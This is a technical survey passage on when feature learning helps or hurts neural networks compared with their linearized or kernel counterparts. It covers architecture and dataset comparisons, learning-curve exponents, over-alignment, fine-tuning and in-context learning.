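The theorem for rotation-invariant kernels makes the wrong prediction for images if one applies it literally. Fashion-MNIST has 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, well below $784^2\approx615{,}000$, so a fully connected kernel would be no better than a linear model if the images lay uniformly on a sphere. In the 2020 experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, the kernel performed about as well as the network, and only the linear model did worse. The effective dimension of the images must therefore be much lower than 784. This is consistent with their model, but it means that a sample count based on the number of pixels is a poor guide to when a network should outperform a kernel.

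A more serious mismatch is that the theorems concern fully connected networks, which have the least advantage over their kernels on images. In experiments by Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks mostly did better in the lazy regime. Convolutional networks keep a clear lead over their kernels on CIFAR-10, but the lower bound does not apply to them. Their filters compare neighbouring pixels, so their tangent kernels are not rotation-invariant.

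One possible explanation is that the hidden directions in photographs are patterns within small patches. A convolutional network has to learn each pattern only once, since it applies the same filters everywhere. A fully connected network would have to learn separate directions for every position where the pattern can appear, which would take far more data. This explanation would reconcile the theory with the results for both architectures, but the learning curves do not test it.

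Other exactly solvable cases have not settled the question. Simon and colleagues list several papers from 2025 that derive exact learning curves or training dynamics for two-layer networks with quadratic activations. They agree that linearized networks overestimate how much data a task requires, but they describe the nonlinear models as separate pieces with no unified framework. For images, the frequency experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues are stronger evidence for hidden directions than the exponents, because many mechanisms could make a network's error fall faster than a kernel's. The experiments changed the property of the inputs that the theory identifies as decisive, and a gap opened between the network's error and the kernel's where there had been almost none.

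## When learned features lower test accuracy

In the frequency experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a gap between the network and the kernel appeared only after the researchers altered the images. On ordinary images, a fully connected network that learns features often predicts less accurately than the same network trained in the lazy regime. The explanations below concern how well the learned features suit the target, the architecture and the amount of data.

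### Results by architecture and dataset

Geiger and colleagues varied the output scale α to move each network between the two regimes. They randomly merged the classes into two groups and trained on 10,000 images at a time. "Gradient flow" in the table means gradient descent with steps small enough to approximate continuous training.

| Network | Dataset | Training | Regime with lower test error |
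|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST | gradient flow | lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | gradient flow | lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 or 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | gradient flow | lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | gradient flow or Adam | lazy |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST, ten principal components | gradient flow | feature learning, slightly |
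| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam | feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Adam | unclear |

For fully connected networks, the result held regardless of depth and after averaging over random initializations. On CIFAR-10, it also held with different optimizers. The one exception was MNIST reduced to the ten directions along which the digits vary most, where feature learning had slightly lower error. For the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the best results came from a narrow range of intermediate output scales.

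The table covers only one training-set size. This matters for the convolutional rows because Göring and colleagues saw a network clearly outperform its kernel on CIFAR-10 only at about that size. Geiger and colleagues cite a follow-up study of a convolutional network on MNIST, in which feature learning outperformed lazy training at every size tested. The learning-curve exponent was 1/2 for feature learning and 1/3 for lazy training, so ten times as much data divided the error by about 3.2 with feature learning and 2.2 with lazy training.

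### Weight decay concentrates the network on a few neurons

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, trace the fully connected result to the number of distinct neurons that a trained network uses. They first confirmed that very wide lazy networks generalized better than feature-learning ones at a range of training-set sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

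The theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each contributing $w\max(0,\theta\cdot x)$. Doubling $\theta$ and halving $w$ leaves this contribution unchanged. For a given contribution, the weight decay penalty $w^2+|\theta|^2$ is smallest when $|w|=|\theta|$, where it equals $2|w||\theta|$. So a penalty on squared weights acts as a penalty on the absolute size of each neuron's contribution.

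Suppose ten neurons with similar directions could share a total contribution of 1. A penalty on squares is 1 if one neuron supplies all of it and 0.1 if they split it evenly, so it favours spreading. A penalty on absolute values is 1 in both cases, so a neuron that fits the data slightly better than the others can supply the whole contribution. With $n$ training examples, the solution under the absolute-value penalty has at most $n$ active directions, however wide the network is. This bound assumes that the solution is unique, which Petrini and colleagues justify with an asymptotic argument. They found the same sparsity without weight decay when the starting weights were very small.

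Lazy training behaves like the penalty on squares. It changes all the random neurons only slightly, so they still point in every direction when training ends.

If the labels depend on a few hidden directions, the network needs only a few well-placed neurons. A few neurons fit a constant function on a sphere poorly, because their bends cancel only if the neurons point evenly in all directions. With a limited number of neurons, the output fluctuates between the training examples.

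### The exponents for smooth and rough targets

Petrini and colleagues calculated what this costs for random targets on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The number $\nu$ measures the target's smoothness, and a larger $\nu$ means that the fine detail in the target is weaker. The squared test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, with

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{\min\{2d,\;2\nu\}}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{\min\{d+2,\;2\nu\}}{d-1}.$$

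The lazy formula is for the infinite-width tangent kernel.

| Dimension $d$ | Smoothness $\nu$ | $\beta$, lazy | $\beta$, feature learning | Tenfold data divides the error by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 or more | 3 | 2.5 | 1,000 (lazy), 316 (feature learning) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 (both) |
| 10 | 10 or more | 2.22 | 1.33 | 167 (lazy), 22 (feature learning) |
| 10 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.6 (both) |

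The formulas come from comparing two sources of error. Neighbouring training examples are about $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ apart, and both methods reproduce patterns in the target that are coarser than this spacing. Neither method can recover the target's finer detail, and this error gives the term $2\nu/(d-1)$ in both formulas. The other source of error is fine detail in the fitted function that the target does not have. After feature learning, the fitted function is a sum of about $n$ ReLU neurons, each with a sharp crease. The lazy function is a sum of $n$ kernel functions, which are smoother for $d>2$ because each averages over the creases of infinitely many random neurons.

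The two regimes perform equally well on a rough target, where the first source dominates. When the target is smooth, the false detail dominates and the smoother model generalizes better. Training only the output weights gives an even smoother kernel, which changes $2d$ to $2d+4$ in the formula, so the exponent for a very smooth target in three dimensions is 5.

The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations support it. Petrini and colleagues fitted a constant function in 2, 3 and 5 dimensions, and random targets of varying smoothness. The measured slopes matched the predictions except for feature learning in two dimensions with many examples. Gradient descent had not finished in that case, and longer training brought the results closer to the theory.

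The tie may also be relevant to the MNIST digits reduced to ten components. Geiger and colleagues found that version harder to fit than the full images, as expected from a rougher target in few dimensions, and the two regimes performed almost equally well on it.

The exponents do not explain the results on full images. The formulas for the two regimes differ only when the lazy exponent is above $(d+2)/(d-1)$, which is always more than 1, and the exponents measured on images are around 0.2 to 0.5. Read literally, the theory then predicts the same exponent for both regimes. The measured exponents are for classification error and the theory is for squared error, but this is unlikely to account for so large a gap. Unlike the random targets, the labels of photographs can be very smooth along some directions and rough along others.

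### Small deformations of an image

Stretching or bending a photograph slightly changes many pixels but hardly ever changes the label. Petrini and colleagues suggest that these deformations are the directions along which a fully connected network with sparse features varies too much. They measured this with the relative sensitivity

$$R=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2},$$

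where $\tau$ is a random smooth deformation that moves each pixel by one position on average, and $\eta$ is random noise that changes the image by the same total amount. A value of 0.5 would mean that a deformation changes the output half as much, in squared terms, as noise of equal size.

$R$ was lower in the lazy regime on all three image datasets, at every training-set size. When a fully connected network learned features from a few CIFAR-10 images, its neurons clustered in a few directions, which did not happen under lazy training. Feature learning also made the networks less sensitive to uninformative pixels at the edges of the images, but this benefit was apparently too small to compensate.

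These measurements are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. Petrini and colleagues did not make a feature-learning network smoother along deformations while keeping everything else fixed, so its higher sensitivity to them could result from some other weakness. The evidence linking this sensitivity to accuracy comes mainly from earlier work, which found a strong correlation between them across many architectures.

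### What convolution changes

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) reports that training makes fully connected networks less invariant to deformations and convolutional networks more invariant, and that the more invariant networks tend to be more accurate. Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures often have no pooling and are not stable to deformations before training, so convolution and pooling alone do not explain the invariance. These networks become stable by learning features, and in 2022 nobody had a good explanation of why.

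*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer for networks with one hidden layer. It calculates how the trained network's kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel as the width and the number of examples grow in proportion. The infinite-width kernel here is the one that describes an infinitely wide network with only its last layer trained.

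In a fully connected network, the data change the kernel only by multiplying it by a single number, which is equivalent to changing the strength of regularization on the output weights. A finite network of this kind therefore cannot beat an infinitely wide one with well-tuned regularization.

A convolutional network has a kernel $K^{ij}$ for every pair of positions, which compares the patch at position $i$ in one image with the patch at position $j$ in the other. With $m$ positions, the trained network's kernel is proportional to

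$$\frac1m\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} Q_{ij}\,K^{ij}(x,x'),$$

and the data determine the whole matrix $Q$. With infinitely many channels, $Q$ is the identity matrix, so the kernel compares only patches at matching positions and gives them all the same weight.

Suppose each image has two patches, and the label depends on an object that can appear in either one. The infinite-width kernel, $\tfrac12(K^{11}+K^{22})$, assigns no similarity between an object on the left of one image and the same object on the right of another. At a finite number of channels, training can raise $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$, which increases the kernel's similarity between such images. If only the left patch mattered, training could instead raise $Q_{11}$ and lower $Q_{22}$. The mechanism requires filters shared across positions, and Aiudi and colleagues find that it is absent from networks that process local patches with separate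 weights for each position.

This fits the earlier evidence that flattened convolutional networks lose the benefit of shared filters as they approach infinite width. But the theory describes weights drawn from a Bayesian posterior, which ordinary training only resembles, and it does not cover the mean-field scaling. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of feature learning in fully connected networks, particularly when the number of examples is close to the number of weights.

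### An intermediate amount of feature learning

Convolutional networks can also learn features too strongly. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) multiplied the output of standard image classifiers by a constant $c$ and divided the learning rate by $c$. As with α, a smaller $c$ means stronger feature learning. They trained VGG-19 and residual networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random starts per setting, and kept only settings in which every run reached 99% training accuracy.

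An intermediate $c$ gave the best test accuracy for every network. On CIFAR-100, one network reached 53.57% at the default $c=1$, with the best learning rate for that value, and 59.76% at $c=1/16$. The default network was thus too lazy by this measure, which is further evidence that learned features help convolutional networks on images. Accuracy fell again when $c$ was smaller than its best value, but this shows only that more feature learning is not always better. Longer training would not have helped, because the networks were already at their peak accuracy.

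Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum with a two-layer ReLU network that separates two noisy clusters of points. They control feature learning through the scale of the starting weights. When this scale is small, training first turns the neurons toward the average of the training examples in their class, while the loss barely changes. The loss then falls while the neurons roughly keep their directions.

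With limited data, the average of the training examples points in a slightly different direction from the true centre of the cluster. Let $\phi$ be the angle between them. A network with a tiny starting scale ends up pointing almost exactly along the training average, so its direction is off by about $\phi$. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. A larger starting scale lets the final direction lie anywhere in a wider cone around the training average. The cone may then contain the true direction, but the network is also more likely to end up in a worse direction, which is over-fitting.

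The over-alignment part of the excess error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\cos\theta}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac1\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\theta$ is the angle between the true direction and the nearest edge of the cone. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\phi=30°$, a cone that has shrunk to a single line gives $\theta=30°$ and costs 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. A cone with a half-angle of 10° leaves $\theta=20°$ and costs 0.7 points, and one with a half-angle of 30° or more costs nothing from this source.

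More data shrinks $\phi$, so the best amount of feature learning depends on how much data there is. With abundant data the training average is accurate, and the best starting scale goes to zero. The theory suggests that the best multiplier $c$ should shrink roughly as $1/(n^2h)$, where $n$ is the training set size and $h$ is the width. Five-layer convolutional networks followed this scaling closely. Doubling the training set at a fixed width would then make the best multiplier about four times smaller.

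Tuning $c$ also helped more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues generated images of ten dog breeds with 32, 64 or 128 effective degrees of freedom, and a poor choice of $c$ reduced accuracy more when that number was higher.

The theory is much narrower than the experiments. It assumes that any two training examples point in broadly similar directions if they share a label and in broadly opposite directions if they don't. It also leaves out stochastic gradients, adaptive optimizers and data augmentation. There is good evidence that an optimum exists in deep networks, but over-alignment may not be its cause.

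### When one gradient step beats every ridge estimator

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, give conditions under which feature learning helps at all. Their network is deep and infinitely wide but has no nonlinearity, and it takes a single gradient step under a feature-learning scaling. If $\mathbf K$ is the matrix of inner products between the $n$ training inputs, divided by their dimension $d$, the kernel of layer $\ell$ after the step is

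$$\mathbf K+\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\;\mathbf K yy^{\top}\mathbf K.$$

The added term points toward the labels $y$ and grows quickly with depth. The middle factor is 1 in the first layer, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth.

Kernel ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant $c_\lambda\ge1$, which reverses some of the shrinkage from the ridge penalty. Suppose the penalty leaves 91% of the signal in a strong direction of the data and 9% in a weak one. Multiplying by 1.1 restores the strong direction to about 100% but raises the weak one only to about 10%. Whether this helps depends on how much of the signal lies in the strong directions, because the multiplication also amplifies noise. Without a ridge penalty, there is no shrinkage to reverse and $c_\lambda=1$.

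The inputs in their analysis have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is $1+\gamma$. The target is linear, $\rho$ is its alignment with that special direction (from −1 to 1), and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Let $\psi=n/d<1$ and $r=(1+\gamma\psi)/(1-\psi)$. Some one-step estimator beats every ridge estimator built on the original kernel if

$$r^2<\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2}<r^3.$$

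For $\psi=0.2$ and $\gamma=10$, $r$ is 3.75, and the window for $\rho^2/\sigma^2$ runs from about 0.13 to 0.48. With noise variance 1, an alignment between about 0.36 and 0.69 is enough for feature learning to help. For a weak special direction with $\gamma=0.25$, the window is 5.5 to 7.2, and no alignment can reach it at that noise level. The upper limit ensures that the original kernel benefits from some ridge penalty. Feature learning may still help outside the window, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

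When the inputs vary equally in all directions ($\gamma=0$), or the special direction is unrelated to the target ($\rho=0$), the step cannot help. With noisy labels, ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2$ has the lowest error, and every one-step estimator does worse. One large step can beat kernels on some nonlinear targets even when the inputs vary equally in all directions, but here both the target and the network are linear. The target has no nonlinear part to learn, so the step can help only by using the structure of the inputs.

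### Reuse against relearning in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also lower test accuracy, because features that change to suit the new task may lose what they learned in pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for diagonal linear networks, which are linear models where each coefficient is a product of two weights, one per layer. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, gradient descent finds the one that minimizes a penalty that depends on the starting weights and the pretrained coefficients.

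| Regime | Penalty on the new coefficients $b_i$ | Suits tasks that |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning, ignores pretraining | sum of $\lvert b_i\rvert$ | need a few features, possibly new ones |
| Lazy, reuses pretrained features | sum of $b_i^2/\lvert p_i\rvert$, where $p_i$ is the pretrained coefficient | need most of the pretrained features |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | sum of $b_i^2$ | need many features, unrelated to pretraining |
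| Intermediate | between these | need a small subset of the pretrained features |

For example, let feature A have a pretrained coefficient of 2 and feature B one of 0.1. A new coefficient of 1 adds 0.5 to the second penalty if it is on A and 10 if it is on B. It adds 1 to the first penalty in either case.

Anguita and colleagues prove that no starting weights combine the strongest preference for few features with the strongest reuse of pretraining. They measure the preference for few features by the penalty's power in $b_i$, which ranges from 1 (strongest preference) to 2, and the reuse of pretraining by its power in $p_i$, which ranges from −1 (full reuse) to 0. The two powers always sum to at least 1, so when the power in $b_i$ is 1, the penalty does not depend on $p_i$.

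The relative size of the two layers' weights before pretraining affects how much feature learning happens during fine-tuning, with smaller first-layer weights leading to more. In calculations, more feature learning hurt performance on the new task when that task used all the pretrained features and helped when it used a tenth of them. With too little pretraining data, it could help even when the new task used all the pretrained features, because those features still needed correcting.

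One test of the idea used a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, for 50 random choices of classes. Scaling down the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and scaling up the whole network reduced it. Starting fine-tuning with a smaller final layer helped at intermediate numbers of examples. The ranking of individual scales was not always consistent, and the experiment did not control how many features the two tasks shared, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the trade-off.

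## What the gaps on different datasets show

Whether learned features help depends on the target, the architecture and the amount of data, and all three can differ between comparisons on different standard datasets. At the original widths, Samarin and colleagues measured a linearization gap of 6 points on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 19 on the ten snake classes from ImageNet. They inferred that feature learning is probably more important for the more complex datasets.

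The inference is plausible because logistic regression on raw pixels already labels about 92% of MNIST test digits correctly, which leaves little for learned features to add. But this also makes percentage-point gaps a poor way to compare MNIST with harder datasets.

### The same gap in three units

The linearized LeNet mislabelled 6.8% of the MNIST test digits, so no network could have beaten it by more than 6.8 points. The standard LeNet beat it by 6.0 points, making 88% fewer errors. On CIFAR-10 the standard LeNet made only 35% fewer errors, and on the snake images AlexNet made 29% fewer than its linearized version.

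The table gives the results in three measures. The error ratio is the linearized network's error rate divided by the standard network's. The odds ratio is the standard network's number of correct answers per mistake divided by the linearized network's. On MNIST, the standard LeNet classified 124 digits correctly for each mistake and the linearized version about 14, for an odds ratio of 9.0.

| Network and dataset | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
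|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, snakes | 18.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| LeNet ×60, MNIST | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| LeNet ×60, CIFAR-10 | 13.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| AlexNet ×4, snakes | 17.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

At the original widths, MNIST has the smallest gap in percentage points but by far the largest error ratio. At ×60 width, the CIFAR-10 gap is 26 times the MNIST gap in percentage points, but the error ratios are close and the odds ratios are even closer. The MNIST error ratio at ×60 is based on only about 110 mistakes by one model and 60 by the other. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the 95% interval for that ratio would be about 1.3 to 2.5, which includes the CIFAR-10 value.

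I don't think any of these units is right in general, so anyone who claims that complex data need "more" feature learning has to specify which unit they are using.

 

Comparing the two widths supports a narrower version of the original inference. Extra width removed most of the linearized LeNet's disadvantage on MNIST, whichever unit is used to measure it, but much less of it on CIFAR-10. Even this narrower inference depends on how well each linearized network fitted its training data.

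### What else differs between the datasets

The snake results are noisy because the test set has only 500 photographs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The standard error of the gap between the standard and linearized networks depends on how often they disagree. It is about 3.1 points if their mistakes are independent, and at least 1.7 points even if the standard network gets every photograph right that the linearized network does.

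A gap of 18.6 points is clearly real. But the 1.6-point difference between the snakes and CIFAR-10 is within the noise, as is the slight fall at ×4 width, so the measurements don't show which of the two datasets is harder, even when the gap is measured in percentage points. Samarin and colleagues also chose the training settings by accuracy on the same 500 photographs, which probably raised both models' scores slightly. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, so their sampling error is at most half a point.

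The snake comparison also uses a different network. AlexNet is about 1,000 times as large as LeNet and was trained on roughly a quarter as many images. The gap tends to grow with the number of training examples, so a small training set could keep the snake gap small however complex the photographs are. The linearized networks also fitted their training data to very different degrees, so solving each linear model exactly would probably change the three gaps by different amounts.

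Even on one dataset, the gap varies widely with architecture and method. Samarin and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results from several studies, and the gaps range from 6.2 to 34.3 points, with error ratios from 1.4 to 4.8. This spread is larger than any difference between datasets in their own experiments. They were puzzled that VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have larger gaps on CIFAR-10 than AlexNet has on the snakes, but the data may have little to do with this.

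The comparisons behind the two smallest CIFAR-10 gaps also use an infinite-width kernel in place of a linearized finite network. Arora and colleagues measured how much this substitution can matter for telling aeroplanes from cars. For pooled networks with 4 to 11 layers, the exact kernel was about 95% accurate, while features from the gradients of a random 128-channel network reached only 53% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. At 21 layers, the difference was 5 points.

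The 2022 study by Samarin and colleagues includes modified versions of MNIST and finds that the gap grows as the task becomes harder. This is a better test than comparing MNIST with photographs of snakes. But a gap in percentage points tends to grow with difficulty even if the standard network's relative advantage stays the same. If the linearized network always makes twice as many errors, the gap is 1 point when the error rates are 2% and 1%, and 20 points when they are 40% and 20%.

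### Same images, different labels

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a cleaner design in their eigenfunction tasks, which keep the CIFAR-10 photographs and change only the labels. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and ResNet-18, each on labels from the eigenfunctions of its own initial kernel.

On these tasks the linearized networks were more accurate than the standard ones with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. When the same images had ordinary labels (the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the other five), the standard networks were more accurate. Since the images were the same in both cases, their complexity cannot determine which model does better.

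The eigenfunction tasks favour the linearized network by design, because the leading eigenfunctions are the easiest for its kernel to learn. Using the signs of an eigenvector's entries as labels weakens this advantage somewhat. The label vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the eigenvector, so about 61% of its squared length lies along the eigenvector.

The training settings probably did not favour the linearized networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose settings that worked well for standard networks on ordinary labels, and linearizing ResNet-18 effectively switched off its batch normalization.

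A repeat of the experiment on MNIST digits used the fully connected network and LeNet. For LeNet, the accuracy curves of the standard and linearized networks crossed at around the 500th eigenfunction. Changing only the labels, with the same images and architecture, can therefore change the sign of the linearization gap.

Standard networks did much better on a second family of tasks, in which the label depends on a single direction $u$ of the input. These inputs were synthetic:

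$$x=y\,u+w,$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $w$ is Gaussian noise in every direction except $u$. Each task had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. To choose the directions, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that for Gaussian inputs, the alignment of the linear function $u\cdot x$ with the initial kernel is

$$A(u)=\big\|\,\mathbb E_x[\nabla^2_{x,w}f(w_0,x)]\,u\,\big\|^2.$$

The matrix inside contains mixed derivatives, which measure how the network's weight gradient changes with the input. Its singular vectors are directions ordered from highest to lowest alignment.

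The convolutional networks and their linearizations both did better on directions with higher alignment, but the networks did much better than the linearizations. This is surprising, because the directions were derived from the linearized model. One possible reason is that the target has only one relevant direction, and a network can strengthen its kernel along that direction during training. The inputs were mostly Gaussian noise, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about the gap on photographs.

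The initial kernel therefore predicted which tasks within a family would be harder for both models, but not which model would be more accurate.

### How a changing kernel lowers accuracy

To find out why the standard networks lost on the eigenfunction tasks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three models on labels from the 400th eigenfunction:

- an ordinary ResNet-18
- its linearization around the random starting weights
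- a linear model that starts from zero and uses the trained ResNet-18's after-kernel.

A linear model using the after-kernel fitted the labels faster than one using the initial kernel but predicted worse, about as badly as the ordinary network. The two models differ only in their kernels, so the change in the kernel accounts for both effects. In linear models built from kernels extracted after different numbers of epochs, accuracy fell sharply within the first few epochs.

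A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. If the starting output is close to zero, training first moves the weights along the label-weighted average gradient. If the target is the $j$-th eigenfunction and data is unlimited, this average has squared length $\lambda_j$. With $n$ examples, sampling error adds a random vector whose squared length is about the sum of all eigenvalues divided by $n$.

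Suppose $\lambda_j=j^{-1.5}$, so the eigenvalues add up to about 2.6. With 10,000 examples, the squared sampling error is about 0.00026. This is negligible for the first eigenfunction, where the useful part is 1. For the 400th, the useful part is only 0.000125, so about two thirds of the squared length of the first movement comes from chance patterns in the training set. If a network adapts its features to this movement, those patterns become easier to fit. A linearized network starts with the same movement, but its features stay fixed and later steps can correct the error.

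The kernel also became more aligned with the training labels when the network was trained on ordinary labels, and in that case test accuracy was good. The first two rows of the table give the length of the label vector's projection onto the span of the kernel matrix's top 50 eigenvectors, as a percentage of the vector's full length.

| First five CIFAR-10 classes against the rest | Fully connected | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
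|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| After training | 63.6% | 83.0% | 96.7% |
| Test accuracy | 67.6% | 75.0% | 81.4% |

The three initial kernels matched the labels about equally well. ResNet-18's kernel matched them least, although ResNet-18 ended up the most accurate. After training, the better a network's kernel matched the labels, the higher its test accuracy. This is weak evidence that a larger change in the kernel is better, because there were only three networks and the match was measured on training labels. Since a similar change lowered accuracy on the eigenfunction tasks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask what is special about standard tasks that makes networks adapt to them so well.

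### Studies that change one thing at a time

A comparison between datasets can support a conclusion about learned features only if the architecture, width, number of classes and number of training examples stay the same. Each dataset also needs a large test set and a fair comparison between the network and its linearized version. The experiment should change only the inputs or only the labels, and the result should hold whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of errors. Ghorbani and colleagues came close to this design when they added noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST images and kept the labels the same.

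Yeom and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether harder images benefit more from feature learning. They generated increasingly varied dog images while keeping the classes and the ResNet-18 architecture the same. Choosing the right strength of feature learning mattered more for the more varied images.

This supports the complexity claim better than the comparison of MNIST with CIFAR-10 does, because it includes only networks that fitted at least 99% of their training images. But Yeom and colleagues measured the benefit in percentage points, and that number can grow simply because the task is harder. They also compared different strengths of feature learning in ordinary networks, so they did not measure a linearization gap. The 99% requirement could also have excluded some of the laziest settings.

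A theory of image data makes the idea of complexity more precise. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose that on real images, the eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel are approximately products of polynomials, each in one principal direction of the data. If the data have variance $\gamma_i$ along direction $i$, and the polynomial has degree $\alpha_i$ in that direction, the eigenvalue is approximately

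$$\lambda=c_{k}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},\qquad k=\sum_i\alpha_i,$$

where $c_k$ depends only on the kernel and the total degree. Take one direction with variance 1 and another with variance 0.05, and set $c_1=c_2=1$ for simplicity. A quadratic function of the first direction has an eigenvalue of 1, while a linear function of the second has 0.05. The kernel would learn the quadratic function first, although the linear one looks simpler.

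Karkada and colleagues proved this approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and found that it works well on several image datasets. They predicted kernel learning curves on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and the SVHN photographs of house numbers using only the covariance of the images and a polynomial decomposition of the labels. Fully connected networks that learned features also learned polynomial targets on CIFAR-5m in the predicted order. This agrees with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who found that tasks have a similar order of difficulty for kernels and networks. It also means that a dataset's difficulty depends on how its labels relate to the main directions of variation in its inputs. But a shared order of difficulty does not determine the size of the accuracy gap between kernels and networks.

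*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) varies the target and keeps the inputs on a circle. In this setting, the infinite-width tangent kernel's eigenvalue for a wave with $k$ cycles falls as $1/k^2$ at any network depth, so a rapidly oscillating target is hard for the kernel to learn even if a small deep network can compute it. The paper's example is a sawtooth made by applying the same folding function $L$ times. It has $2^{L-1}$ peaks, but a network of $L$ layers with two neurons each computes it exactly.

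They proved that the kernel needs on the order of $4^L$ examples to learn the sawtooth, while the number that the best possible method needs grows only as a power of $L$. With all unknown constants set to 1 and a two-layer kernel, their lower bound on the ratio of the two sample counts does not pass 1 until about $L=13$, and it reaches about 3,000 at $L=20$. Gradient descent does not match the best possible method, because it fails to fit the sawtooth even at moderate depths.

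Ganguli and Constantinescu used sparse parities, where the label is the product of a few of many $\pm1$ inputs. A standard two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On smooth targets, the kernel did as well as the network or better. They attribute the gap on parities to a mismatch between the target and the kernel's bias toward smooth functions. This agrees with the relabelled CIFAR-10 experiments, although parities and waves on a circle are very different from photographs.

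Two studies from late 2026 test the link between difficult tasks and learned features outside image classification. Both concern in-context learning, in which a model receives a few solved examples of a new task in its input and must solve another example without changing its weights. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) trains a model with fixed random features on a set of regression tasks. With up to four training tasks, the model's predictions on new tasks stayed close to those of a method that memorizes the training tasks. With about 64, they were close to those of ridge regression, which works on any task of this kind. In a three-dimensional version, four tasks were enough for this when the researchers chose them to vary equally in all directions.

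*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) calculates when a kernel or a feature-learning model does better on tasks that each depend on one direction of the input. The kernel has an advantage from memorization when there is plenty of training data but few distinct tasks, and adding tasks removes it. The kernel can also do better when the number of solved examples in the input differs greatly between training and testing. Even with the same type of target, the apparent benefit of feature learning could therefore reverse between two datasets that differ in these quantities.
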